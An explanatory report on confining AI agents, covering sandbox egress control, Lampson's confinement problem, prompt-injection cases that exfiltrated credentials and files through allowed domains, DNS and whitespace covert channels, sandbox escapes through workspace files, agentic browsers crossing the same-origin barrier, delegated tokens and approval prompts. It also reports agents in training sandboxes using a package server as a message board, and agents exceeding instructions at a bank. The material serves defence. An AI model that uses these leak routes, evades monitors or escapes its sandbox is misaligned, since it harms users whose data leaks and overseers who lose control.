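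The case for a separate principal gets stronger as the agent works longer and with less supervision. An agent that sorts invoices every night resembles an employee more than a tool. A company would want to identify the agent's actions, limit it to the invoices and be able to revoke its access without closing anyone else's account. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in MXC, recommending process isolation for coding agents and session isolation for sustained work that runs alongside the user's own.

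Microsoft requires that an agent never have more permissions than the user who started it. A restricted token's restricting list ensures this automatically, since the second access check can only take rights away. When the agent has a separate account instead, Windows checks only the agent's SIDs. If an administrator shares the payroll folder with the agent, an employee who cannot open that folder might be able to ask the agent what is in it. Designers therefore have to compare the agent's permissions with those of each person who uses it.

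A restricting list, as in the StockTicker example, can combine the user's and the agent's identities. If the list included a SID for the agent, the agent could never exceed the user's authority, and an administrator could reduce or withdraw the agent's access without changing the user's. This works for files on one computer, where a single system checks both identities, but an online service that receives only the user's login cannot check the agent's identity.

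## How data leaves a sandbox by permitted routes

Sandboxing can aim to stop a program from damaging the system or from passing on information it is allowed to read. DropMyRights did the first for the browser but didn't attempt the second, so a hijacked browser could still send the user's letters to a stranger.

The second aim matters more for agents because people give them documents on purpose. Codex can read most of a developer's files by default, and Claude Cowork can read any folder the user mounts in its virtual machine. Once a process has read a file, access checks on that file can't stop it from copying the contents anywhere it can write or connect.

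### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the second aim. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data, for example to calculate income tax. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from sending that data to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but they don't stop it from passing on the data it received for the job.

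Leaks are also harder to notice than bad work. A customer whose tax comes out wrong has the incorrect figures as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson described three types of route that a leak can take:

- **Storage channels.** The service writes something, such as a file, that an unconfined program can read at the time or later.
- **Legitimate channels.** The service hides data in output that it is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill, a copy of which goes to the service's owner.
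- **Covert channels.** The service uses an effect that nobody intended to carry information. It might slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can observe.

Forbidding the service to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. A weaker rule requires any program the service calls to be either trusted or itself confined. The customer, rather than the service, should also determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. If enforcing that takes too many resources, the system can at least limit how much information a covert channel carries. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 reply that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow it unreasonably.

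In Lampson's terms, the user of an AI agent is the customer and the agent is the service. Unlike Lampson's customer, who distrusted the service's owner, a user may trust the company that made the agent and still lose data, because prompt injection lets an outsider direct the agent. Complete isolation is also impossible for most agents, since the harness has to send text to a model on a company's servers.

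### An instruction from the user

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's own staff sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. Most of the prompt described routine setup work, but it also included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. The agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

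This result comes from a single prompt, so it is not a general success rate for attacks. Anthropic reports much lower rates on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

Anthropic says its model-level defenses failed because they look for actions that depart from the user's request. Here the employee had supplied the harmful instruction, so sending the credentials was part of the request, and the software that screens for suspicious behavior had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would also have sent the credentials.

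Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked. A file restriction could have kept the agent from reading the credentials, or a network restriction could have blocked the connection. Neither depends on who wrote the instruction. Staff also created a new risk during the exercise by sharing the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, where some of its other agents could read it. They added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

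### An address the sandbox had to allow

Egress control limits where a process may send data over a network. When Claude Cowork launched in January 2026, code in its virtual machine could connect only to a short list of domains. The list included the domain of Anthropic's API, through which programs use its models, because Cowork could not work without it.

Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use that address. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a document with hidden instructions causes the agent to upload a user's confidential real-estate files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The user doesn't have to approve anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the report but had not fixed the problem.

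Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The virtual machine still limited the loss, since the agent could take files only from the folder the user had mounted.

Anthropic maintains that the model's defenses could not have helped in this case either, because there was nothing anomalous to detect. This argument is less convincing here than in the phishing exercise, because the instruction came from a document rather than the user, and these defenses are meant to resist such instructions. PromptArmor fooled Claude Haiku in its main demonstration, and a separate test succeeded against Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor considered more resistant. But the destination would not have revealed the attack, because Cowork contacts the same address during normal work.

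Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks settings that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because, at the server, a Cowork request looks like any other customer's.

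Anthropic now treats an allowed domain as a grant of every function available there. If *A* is the set of allowed addresses and *F*(*a*) is the set of functions that address *a* offers, the agent can use

⋃ *F*(*a*), for all *a* in *A*.

The person who wrote the allowlist may have considered only one function of each address. In this case, Anthropic needed to allow requests to its models, but the same address also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Keeping the user's API key out of the virtual machine didn't prevent the upload, because the attacker supplied another key.

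Servers that distribute software packages create a similar problem, because developers often let agents access them to install what a project needs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's training and test sandboxes wrote files to such a server, using it as a message board, and also reached the internet through it. The message board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

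Even looking up an address can leak data. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into numeric addresses, and a program can hide information in the names it looks up. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites an OpenAI research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover. NVIDIA recommends letting sandboxed programs use only trusted DNS servers.

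Filters can also have ordinary programming errors. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported an error in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that could let an agent send data beyond its approved destinations. In Anthropic's experience, the established components of its sandboxes were dependable, but the filter it had built itself failed.

Some companies also scan outgoing data for known secrets. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that such a scan misses a key that an agent has encoded as a pattern of spaces in text. This is similar to hiding data in the bill in Lampson's example.

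### Workspace files that run outside the sandbox

An agent without network access can still help an attacker steal data. If a hijacked agent alters a build or test script in its workspace and the developer later runs that script outside the sandbox, it can read a letter in the documents folder and send it anywhere.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have to run anything, because code editors and their extensions routinely read a project's settings, look for its tools and start its automatic tasks, often outside the agent's sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings about four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent escaped the sandbox by writing something that a program outside it later ran or trusted.

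In one of the seven, the agent instead contacted a background service on the same computer that had more rights than the agent and could do the forbidden work. This violates Lampson's rule that any program a confined program calls must be trusted or confined. The service was not confined, and it could not be trusted because it would act for whoever contacted it.

Cohen and colleagues have a commercial interest in the problem, because their employer, Pillar Security, sells software that monitors this kind of handoff. But the makers of Cursor and Codex fixed the flaws in their products. Google accepted two findings about Antigravity as valid but considered them hard to exploit, because a developer would first have to trust a project containing an attacker's text. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking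 them*. Developers often download projects from strangers, so the need for that trust offers limited reassurance.

A project's settings can also cause harm before the agent starts work. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, and those settings could contain a hook, which is a command that runs automatically. Opening a downloaded project just to review it could therefore run a command chosen by the project's author.

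A public vulnerability record, GCVE (2025), lists one flaw of this type as fixed in version 1.0.111 of Claude Code. The security company Check Point found that project settings could also redirect Claude Code's traffic and expose the user's API key. Claude Code now reads and runs a project's settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

NVIDIA would prevent agents from changing any configuration file for the agent or its extensions, even inside the workspace, so that they can't plant such settings themselves. The user could not approve an exception and would have to edit the file by hand. Codex has a narrower rule that protects three subfolders of the workspace. But rules based on folder names can miss files. One of the Cursor flaws made it possible to bypass such a rule because Git can keep its data in a folder with a different name.

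Even when configuration files are protected, a coding agent must still be able to change source code. NVIDIA recommends running the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox, so that altered code gains fewer rights when the editor runs it. Tracekit Box, an open-source system, runs each agent in a small virtual machine, where it works on a copy of the project. The host computer decides whether to copy each changed file back, and changes to sensitive files need explicit consent. Neither approach protects a developer who accepts a harmful change and then runs the program elsewhere with full rights.

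### Limiting the loss

Sandboxing is still useful despite these routes. To steal a file, an attacker needs a program that can read it and a way to get the contents out. Restricting either one reduces the possible loss, even if the model follows every instruction the attacker gives it.

The simplest way to restrict reading is to block access to files the agent doesn't need. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace except for files the task strictly requires, and prefers to allow those reads only while the sandbox is starting. These are recommendations, but NVIDIA considers egress control mandatory. As with Codex's offline account, broad read access is less dangerous when an agent cannot send data out.

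Passwords and access keys need separate treatment because a thief can use them long after the agent has stopped. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) observes that an agent holding a key can reveal it as well as use it. The paper proposes letting the agent request a narrow action, which a trusted broker carries out with a key the agent never receives. Tracekit Box applies a similar idea to web requests. The agent gets a meaningless placeholder, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real key only in requests to approved addresses.

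*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a commercial system of this kind. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, although the researchers could not find the key in the sandbox's environment settings, the file locations they checked or the request the code had prepared. The system did not attach the key to requests they sent to unrelated services. All 16 security checks passed, but the test was small and the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

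Withholding a key from an agent doesn't reduce what the key permits, so a hijacked agent can still ask the broker to delete a project if the key allows deletion. Kenney and colleagues scored threats from 1 to 25 by judging their likelihood and impact. They judged that their system reduced the score for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15.

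Egress control can be much stricter than a list of domains inside the sandbox. A virtual machine in Tracekit Box has no network card, so every connection must go through the host. A request for an unlisted address waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Ghosh acknowledges that the system controls where an agent may connect but not what it sends there, so it could still have the problem Cowork had with an approved address.

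### What newer sandboxes enforce

Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a Linux sandbox that can distinguish between functions at the same network address. It is designed for agents that run many short commands on a developer's computer, and it needs no administrator rights. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read or change. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the command is doing, such as whether it may contact a particular address.

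A Sandlock policy can allow web requests by method, host and path, so it could let an agent read documentation on a site but not upload files there. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the sandboxed programs trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read the requests. Otherwise, Sandlock can check only the destination. Even a path rule would not have solved Cowork's problem if Cowork itself needed to upload files, because the rule doesn't identify whose account receives them. Anthropic's proxy checks the session token for that reason.

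Sandlock can also change a command's permissions while the command runs. Installing a project's packages requires the internet, but running its tests may not, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when the tests start. Sandlock can hold a command's file changes until someone accepts or discards them, but it cannot retrieve data already sent over the network.

Another feature divides a task into stages with different permissions. In one example from Wang and Zheng, the first stage reads a private file and passes its contents to a second stage, which converts the text to capital letters. Code that takes over the second stage receives that text but cannot open the private folder. Wang and Zheng apply this division to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A developer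 could let one stage read web pages without giving it network access, and keep the content of those pages away from the stage that has network access.

The separation depends on what passes between the stages, because a hijacked stage can still send misleading text to the next one and Sandlock does not evaluate that text. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a legitimate step often needs all three parts of the trifecta, in which case it may not be possible to divide the task.

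They ran ten checks of Sandlock's rules, all of which behaved as intended, and measured its cost on one Linux computer:

| Measurement | Without a sandbox | Sandlock | Docker, a common container system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a very short command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Database requests per second | Baseline | Same, within normal variation | About 76% of baseline |
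| Small network message and reply, when Sandlock's supervisor checks each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The extra 35 microseconds would hardly matter to an agent whose model requests take 0.1 to 10 seconds. Python, Node and other common development tools ran without modification once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng did not test Sandlock against attackers trying to break out. Because Sandlock relies on the computer's own kernel, they recommend small virtual machines for hostile code from many users.

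*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) argues that fixed rules are often too loose or too strict for software projects. Its system intercepts the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system. Standing rules decide common requests, and a language model judges whether the others seem safe and necessary for the task. In one test, a tool checked a code change as advertised but also tried to delete a system file. The tool's output showed no sign of the attempt, so a monitor that read only the agent's conversation would have missed it. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its work.

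Across 340 attacks, AgentBouncer reduced the success rate from 99.41 percent to 10.59 percent, with the remaining attacks succeeding because of the model's errors. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, but each task took an average of 47 seconds longer and cost $0.0036 more. AgentBouncer is far slower than Sandlock's kernel rules.

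## Agents that use the user's logged-in websites

A sandbox on the user's computer can stop an agent from opening a letter in the documents folder, but not from reading a copy of that letter in the user's webmail. The copy is on the mail provider's servers, which never receive the agent's Windows access token. They identify the user by a cookie instead, a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser.

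A typical login works like this:

1. The browser sends the user's name and password to the website's server.
2. The server checks them and returns a session cookie containing a long random value that stands for this login.
3. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to the same site.
4. The server looks up the value, finds the account it belongs to and does what the request asks.

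The cookie identifies an account but doesn't show which process sent the request, what rights that process has on its own computer, or whether a person was involved.

An agentic browser lets an AI agent read web pages and act on them using the user's logged-in sessions. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes how the harness's tool calls in such a browser are actions such as clicking or typing. When the agent clicks "Pay", the browser attaches the same cookie to the request as it would if the user had clicked.

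Restricting the browser's Windows token therefore does little to protect online accounts. A hijacked browser running under DropMyRights could still have transferred money through the bank's website. Codex's offline account would prevent the transfer, but only by blocking all internet access.

### The barrier between websites

Browsers protect online accounts with the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. The policy stops a script on one website from reading pages that belong to another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. If a user has a hostile page open in one tab and a bank in the next, scripts on the hostile page can't read the account balance or the bank's cookies. The policy also covers frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, so an advertisement in a frame can't read the email displayed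 around it.

A hijacked Chrome renderer could originally ignore this policy. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google fixed this for all desktop users by limiting each renderer to data from one site, even when a page contains frames from others. The change also protects against Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that read memory through side effects of how processors work. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, the process sandbox protects the computer's files and devices, while Site Isolation protects the user's other websites.

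The same-origin policy and Site Isolation restrict code from websites, but not the user, who can copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into any other. An agent in the browser is in the same position as the user, so it can read one page and type what it read into another, and the browser treats this as ordinary use.

People often use an agent because it can carry information from one website to another. Someone planning a trip may want it to take dates from an email and enter them on an airline's site. But if a page in the task contains a prompt injection, the agent can carry data to the attacker in the same way. The barrier between the two sites then depends entirely on how well the model resists the injected text.

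### Seven agentic browsers tested

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how far this had already happened. They examined seven products in late January and early February 2026, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which they tested with and without its Agent Mode.

The tests used harmless web pages about a fictional person called Alice. The main page said Alice liked cats. A frame inside it, from a different origin, said she liked horses, and a page in another tab mentioned koalas. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If an agent's answer included horses, it had read the frame. Other pages tested whether agents could read text boxes, type into them or follow instructions on the page.

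Agents don't behave the same way every time, so the researchers recorded that an agent did something after one success. After a failure, they tried at least three more times in new chats. They could not always tell whether the software prevented an action or the model declined it. The difference matters because a cleverer prompt injection might change the model's response but could not give it access that the software blocks.

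| Product | Read a frame from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Typed into a page at the user's request | Read a masked password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | After permission to enter Agent Mode | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
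| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Four products could both read a frame from another origin and type into a page, the two abilities an attacker needs to move data between sites. The researchers demonstrated a theft on one of them, Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, a malicious page obtained the text of a frame from another origin, and in the other, a malicious frame obtained the text of the page around it. The second is more worrying because any page that displays ads contains frames from third parties. The first is less of a risk to private data because many sites refuse to load inside another site's page or restrict their cookies there.

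Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no working injection for Gemini, Claude or Comet, but they did not try to develop sophisticated ones. The Atlas demonstration also used a simplified injection, and OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end attack. That fairly describes the demonstration's limits, but the study was mainly about what an injection could reach once it succeeded.

Claude for Chrome, an extension with permission to access every site, had the unusual ability to run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. The researchers had turned on a setting that Anthropic labels as high risk, which lets the extension act without asking.

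Firefox's agent was the most limited. It received information about a page only when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button, and the text that Firefox sent left out frames entirely. This resembles Chromium's decision to give a renderer only the file that the user picks. It also meant that the agent could do little except summarize. Microsoft's Copilot could not read frames or type, but it was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different origins. (The study received some of its funding from Microsoft.)

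Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their memory of earlier chats. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, using information from several pages. The list would have been wrong if one of those pages had given false information about her. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site that injects no instructions but lists a false telephone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognize the site as a fraud at the time, yet repeat the number weeks later, when its memory no longer records the source.

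Agents also break the same-origin policy when nobody is attacking them. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of these violations and found them frequent in existing products, with and without attacks. They also added an enforcement mechanism to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and report that it kept the browser useful and slowed it only slightly.

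Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended in their paper that users avoid agentic browsers for the time being. On their web page for the public, they advise only caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. The table records how these products behaved in early 2026, which may have changed since because they are updated quickly.

### How separate leaks combine

The University of Washington study looked at what agents could access. In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a more general account of how data moves through an agentic browser. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones:

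- the chat, including the harness and the conversation so far;
- the servers of outside companies, such as the one that runs the model;
- the websites the user visits, each a zone of its own;
- the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and files.

Each of the agent's tools moves data from one zone to another. Trail of Bits names four kinds of movement that can violate the boundaries between zones.

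| Name | Movement of data | What its tests exposed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From an untrusted source into the chat | The agent repeated false statements from a stranger's document |
| CTX_IN | From a website into the chat | Personal data from a site where the user was logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat into a website or the browser's records | The user was in an attacker's account without knowing it |
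| CTX_OUT | From the chat to the outside | The contents of the conversation |

An injection alone often does limited harm, such as misleading the user. If the attacker also has a way to send data out, the injection can reveal the conversation. Adding a tool that opens websites with the user's cookies exposes every account the user is logged in to. In other tests, Trail of Bits obtained a user's approximate location from personalized search results, and contact names and parts of messages from an Instagram account.

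The Instagram case is a problem for any defense based on origins. The attacker's text arrived as a direct message, so it had the same origin as the private messages the attacker wanted. The same-origin policy cannot separate a stranger's text from the user's correspondence when one website displays both, as webmail, social networks and shared documents do.

Trail of Bits did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, so the results cannot show how common each weakness was. It also found that many agentic browsers ran Chromium versions that were weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could then combine a prompt injection with an ordinary browser flaw of the kind the process sandbox is meant to contain.

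### Limiting the sites in a task

One option is to limit the agent to the websites it needs for a task, as Google has done for Gemini in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets of origins for each session. The agent may read pages from the first set, and may read, click and type on pages from the second. Data from either set can move only to origins in the second.

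If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe's site belongs in *R* and the grocery store in *W*, while the user's mail and bank belong in neither. If a comment on the recipe page hijacks the agent, Chrome still doesn't send the model any mail. The agent also can't post the user's address on the recipe site, because it isn't allowed to type there. It could still fill the cart with the wrong things, since the task requires access to the cart.

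A web address can contain stolen data, so opening the address may leak that data. Chrome therefore allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public.

A separate component, which Google calls a gating function, decides which sites are relevant. When the agent proposes to open a new site, a second model checks whether the site fits the user's request. This model sees only a description of the proposed action, not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that this separation is worthwhile because, in many defenses, the model that checks for attacks reads the same hostile page as the model it protects, so an attacker can try to fool both.

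The same paper argues that even a 1 percent failure rate is too high for an agent with access to money or messages. If each of *n* attacks has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 100 independent attacks has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. Real attacks aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

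Google's gating function is still a model, and it evaluates proposals from an agent that may have read hostile text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Enforcement is more reliable than the decision, because once Chrome has excluded a site, the browser can withhold the site's content even if the model requests it.

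The first version tracked only the second set, the sites where the agent may act. Google planned to adjust the rest after seeing how the limits affected real tasks. University of Washington tests about two months after Google's announcement found that Gemini still read frames from another origin. A relevance check might have allowed this, though, because those frames contained part of the answer to the user's question.

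Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that needs no judgment about relevance. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and counts each file as an origin too:

- If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- If it has one entry, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
- If it has two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

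The rule would stop most of the thefts in Trail of Bits' tests. It would also stop the grocery order, because after reading the recipe the agent could send requests only to the recipe's site. A web search returns text from many sources, so the agent could do nothing online after a search. The rule would still allow an attack that stays within one site, such as a message that gets the agent to reply with the user's other messages.

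Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest several directions between these two designs, including a separate agent for each origin and records of where each piece of information came from. They also discuss ceLLMate, a research system in which websites supply rules for agents and the browser enforces them. ceLLMate depends on web developers to write the rules and get them right.

### Working logged out

A simpler defense is to give the agent a browser without the user's cookies. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term measure. The agent's tools run in a separate browser instance, where they can't access or change the user's logins or history. If a page hijacks the agent and sends it to the user's bank, the bank's server receives no session cookie and returns the public login page.

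A logged-out agent starts with no access to the user's website accounts, much as a new Windows account starts with no access to the user's files, and the user adds only the access the task needs. Atlas's Agent Mode offered this kind of choice, and the researchers had to select its logged-in setting before it would load pages with the user's cookies. Anthropic takes a narrower precaution in Claude for Chrome, which blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks, entirely.

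A logged-out agent can compare flight prices or read documentation, but it can't see the user's bookings or reply to a message. Trail of Bits suggests that the user could log in again inside the agent's browser when a task requires it. This is extra work, but it exposes only the account the user chose. The agent can then do anything that login permits, so if the user logs in to webmail to let it find an invoice, it can also send mail and empty the inbox. Logging out also doesn't protect the user's conversation with the agent, because an injected instruction can still make the agent send it elsewhere.

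### A token narrower than the login

OAuth, a standard that many online services use, provides a web counterpart to the restricted token. A service can issue a program a token that permits only part of what the user's account can do. Developers call this an access token, but "delegated token" avoids confusion with the unrelated Windows access token. The token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions that the service defines. Gmail, for example, has separate scopes for reading and sending mail.

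If *U* is the set of actions the user's account may perform and *S* the set that the scopes allow, the program can perform at most

*U* ∩ *S*.

This has the same form as *R*(*T*) ∩ *R*(*Q*), the limit on a Windows process with a restricting list, so here too the program never has more authority than the user.

Suppose a user asks an agent to list the invoices that arrived by email this week. With a delegated token, the task could go as follows:

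1. The harness opens the mail service's consent page in the user's browser and requests the scope for reading mail.
2. The user logs in on that page, sees which program is asking and for what, and agrees. The harness receives neither the password nor the session cookie.
3. The mail service issues a token that allows reading and expires after a set time, often about an hour.
4. The harness requests this week's messages and attaches the token. The service confirms that the token is valid and covers reading, then returns the messages.
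5. One message contains an injected instruction, and the model asks the harness to forward a private letter to a stranger. The harness sends the request with the same token. The service finds no scope for sending and refuses.
6. The agent finishes the list. The token expires, or the user revokes it, and the user's own login continues to work.

In the fifth step, the mail service refuses the request on its own server, so the refusal doesn't depend on the harness or on the model noticing the attack. The table compares this token with the cookies in the user's ordinary browser.

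| Request by the agent | With the browser's session cookies | With the read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Read this week's invoices | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read an old message from a doctor | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forward a message to a stranger | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete the whole inbox | Allowed | Refused |
| Open the user's bank account | Allowed if the user is logged in there | Refused |

A read-only token would also have protected Summer Yue's inbox from OpenClaw, but the agent could not have used it to tidy the mail.

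The second row shows the main weakness. The task concerns one week's invoices, but the scope covers all the mail. Services define scopes by type of action and seldom by sender or date. Broad access is especially risky for email because other websites send password-reset links and login codes there. A hijacked agent that can only read mail may therefore be able to get into other accounts, if it can also use or send what it finds. JPMorganChase also warns in its guidance on agents that individually authorized actions can produce unintended results in combination. An agent with a narrow mail token therefore still needs egress control.

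Delegated tokens also fail to restrict an agent that can grant them to itself. An agent in a logged-in browser can reach the consent page and click the button that approves access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* shows that text on a web page can lead agents to approve access that the user's task never mentioned. The user should therefore give consent in a browser that the agent doesn't control. A narrow token also doesn't restrict an agent that has the user's session cookies, because the agent can use those instead.

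Finally, the service has to offer suitable tokens. Large mail and calendar providers do, but many shops, clinics and local authorities have only a website built for people. With those, the user must either give the agent a complete login or do the task by hand.

### JPMorgan refuses the complete login

Banks have begun to make that choice for their customers. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced on an earnings call that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. Letting any agent in was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to *'You don't want rogue agents'*, Hong's (2026) report for Fortune. A spokesperson told Fortune that the bank stops agents when it detects them using credentials obtained from customers, but supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking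 providers.

Open banking lets a customer give another company access to account data without sharing a password. Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September 2026, can receive balances, transactions and investment holdings through Plaid, an open-banking intermediary. JPMorgan thus rejects agents that use a session cookie to act as the customer, but accepts connections that use a delegated token, whose limits the bank can see.

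There is little evidence of actual harm at JPMorgan. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents had reached customer accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify it. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* that other large American banks are also restricting agents.

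JPMorgan also has a commercial interest in the decision. An agent that could log in as the customer might compare interest rates every day and move savings to whichever bank paid most, which would make deposits more expensive to keep. Customers who relied on the agent might also see fewer of the bank's own offers. Dimon said that JPMorgan was building tools too, which could mean security measures or services that compete with outside agents. These commercial interests don't make the security reason false, since a hijacked agent with a complete login could make payments, and the bank may have to deal with the losses.

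In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok limited access to its investment platform. The assistants can analyze a customer's portfolio, set up savings plans and place trades. The customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. A hijacked assistant therefore could not send the customer's savings to a stranger, though it could still propose a bad investment.

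A bank can enforce such limits only if it can tell an agent from a customer. It may be able to recognize an agent that logs in from a company's data center by its network address. An agent that works inside the customer's own browser, using a cookie from the customer's earlier login, looks much more like the customer. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service, are developing a protocol called Poppy through which a personal agent would identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. The protocol would help banks recognize agents that follow it, but an attacker would have good reason to build an agent that doesn't.

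## Asking the user to approve: Windows prompts and agent prompts

Scalable Capital's customers have to approve each trade that an AI assistant proposes. Most schemes that restrict a program's rights include a similar step, because even a well-restricted program sometimes needs extra permissions. Internet Explorer's broker asked before it installed an ActiveX control, and Codex asks before it runs a command outside its sandbox. These prompts protect users only if they are still paying attention and can tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Microsoft collected a lot of evidence on this after Windows Vista began asking people to approve changes to their computers.

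### Two tokens for one administrator

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Vista, lets administrators do their daily work without administrator rights. In *User Account Control*, a post on Microsoft's blog about building Windows 7, Fathi reported that 75 percent of machines had a single account with full administrator rights.

When an administrator logs in to Vista, Windows creates two access tokens. One carries full administrator rights. The other is a filtered token, similar to the one DropMyRights produced at its normal level, and programs run with it by default. Switching to the full token works like this:

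1. A program requests administrator rights, for example to install software.
2. Windows switches to a "secure desktop" that belongs to the system, and displays the program's name and publisher.
3. The user allows or cancels the request. Someone with a standard account has to enter an administrator's password.
4. If the user allows it, the program runs with the full token.

The secure desktop stops other programs from drawing over the prompt, for instance to replace an unknown publisher's name with Microsoft's.

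### How people answered

In Vista's first months, people saw a prompt in half of their sessions, and 775,312 different programs and tasks produced prompts. By August 2008, only 168,149 programs and tasks did, and people saw a prompt in a third of their sessions. Developers had rewritten software that didn't need administrator rights, and people also install less software as a computer gets older.

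Home administrators approved 89 percent of prompts in the original Vista and 91 percent after its first major update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because someone who has just started an installer has good reason to approve it. A laboratory study gives stronger evidence, since only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts that highlighted verified publishers and the file's origin, 83 percent could explain them. The study didn't test whether this better understanding led people to refuse malicious requests more often.

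DeVaan's *Update on UAC* compares two settings in a test version of Windows 7. One group saw a prompt for every change that needed administrator rights, while the other saw them only when programs tried to make such changes. People found more than two prompts in a session irritating. About 1 session in 7 had more than two with the stricter setting, compared with 1 in 24 with the quieter one. The two groups had similar rates of malware infection, so the extra prompts offered no measurable protection. Microsoft made the quieter setting the default.

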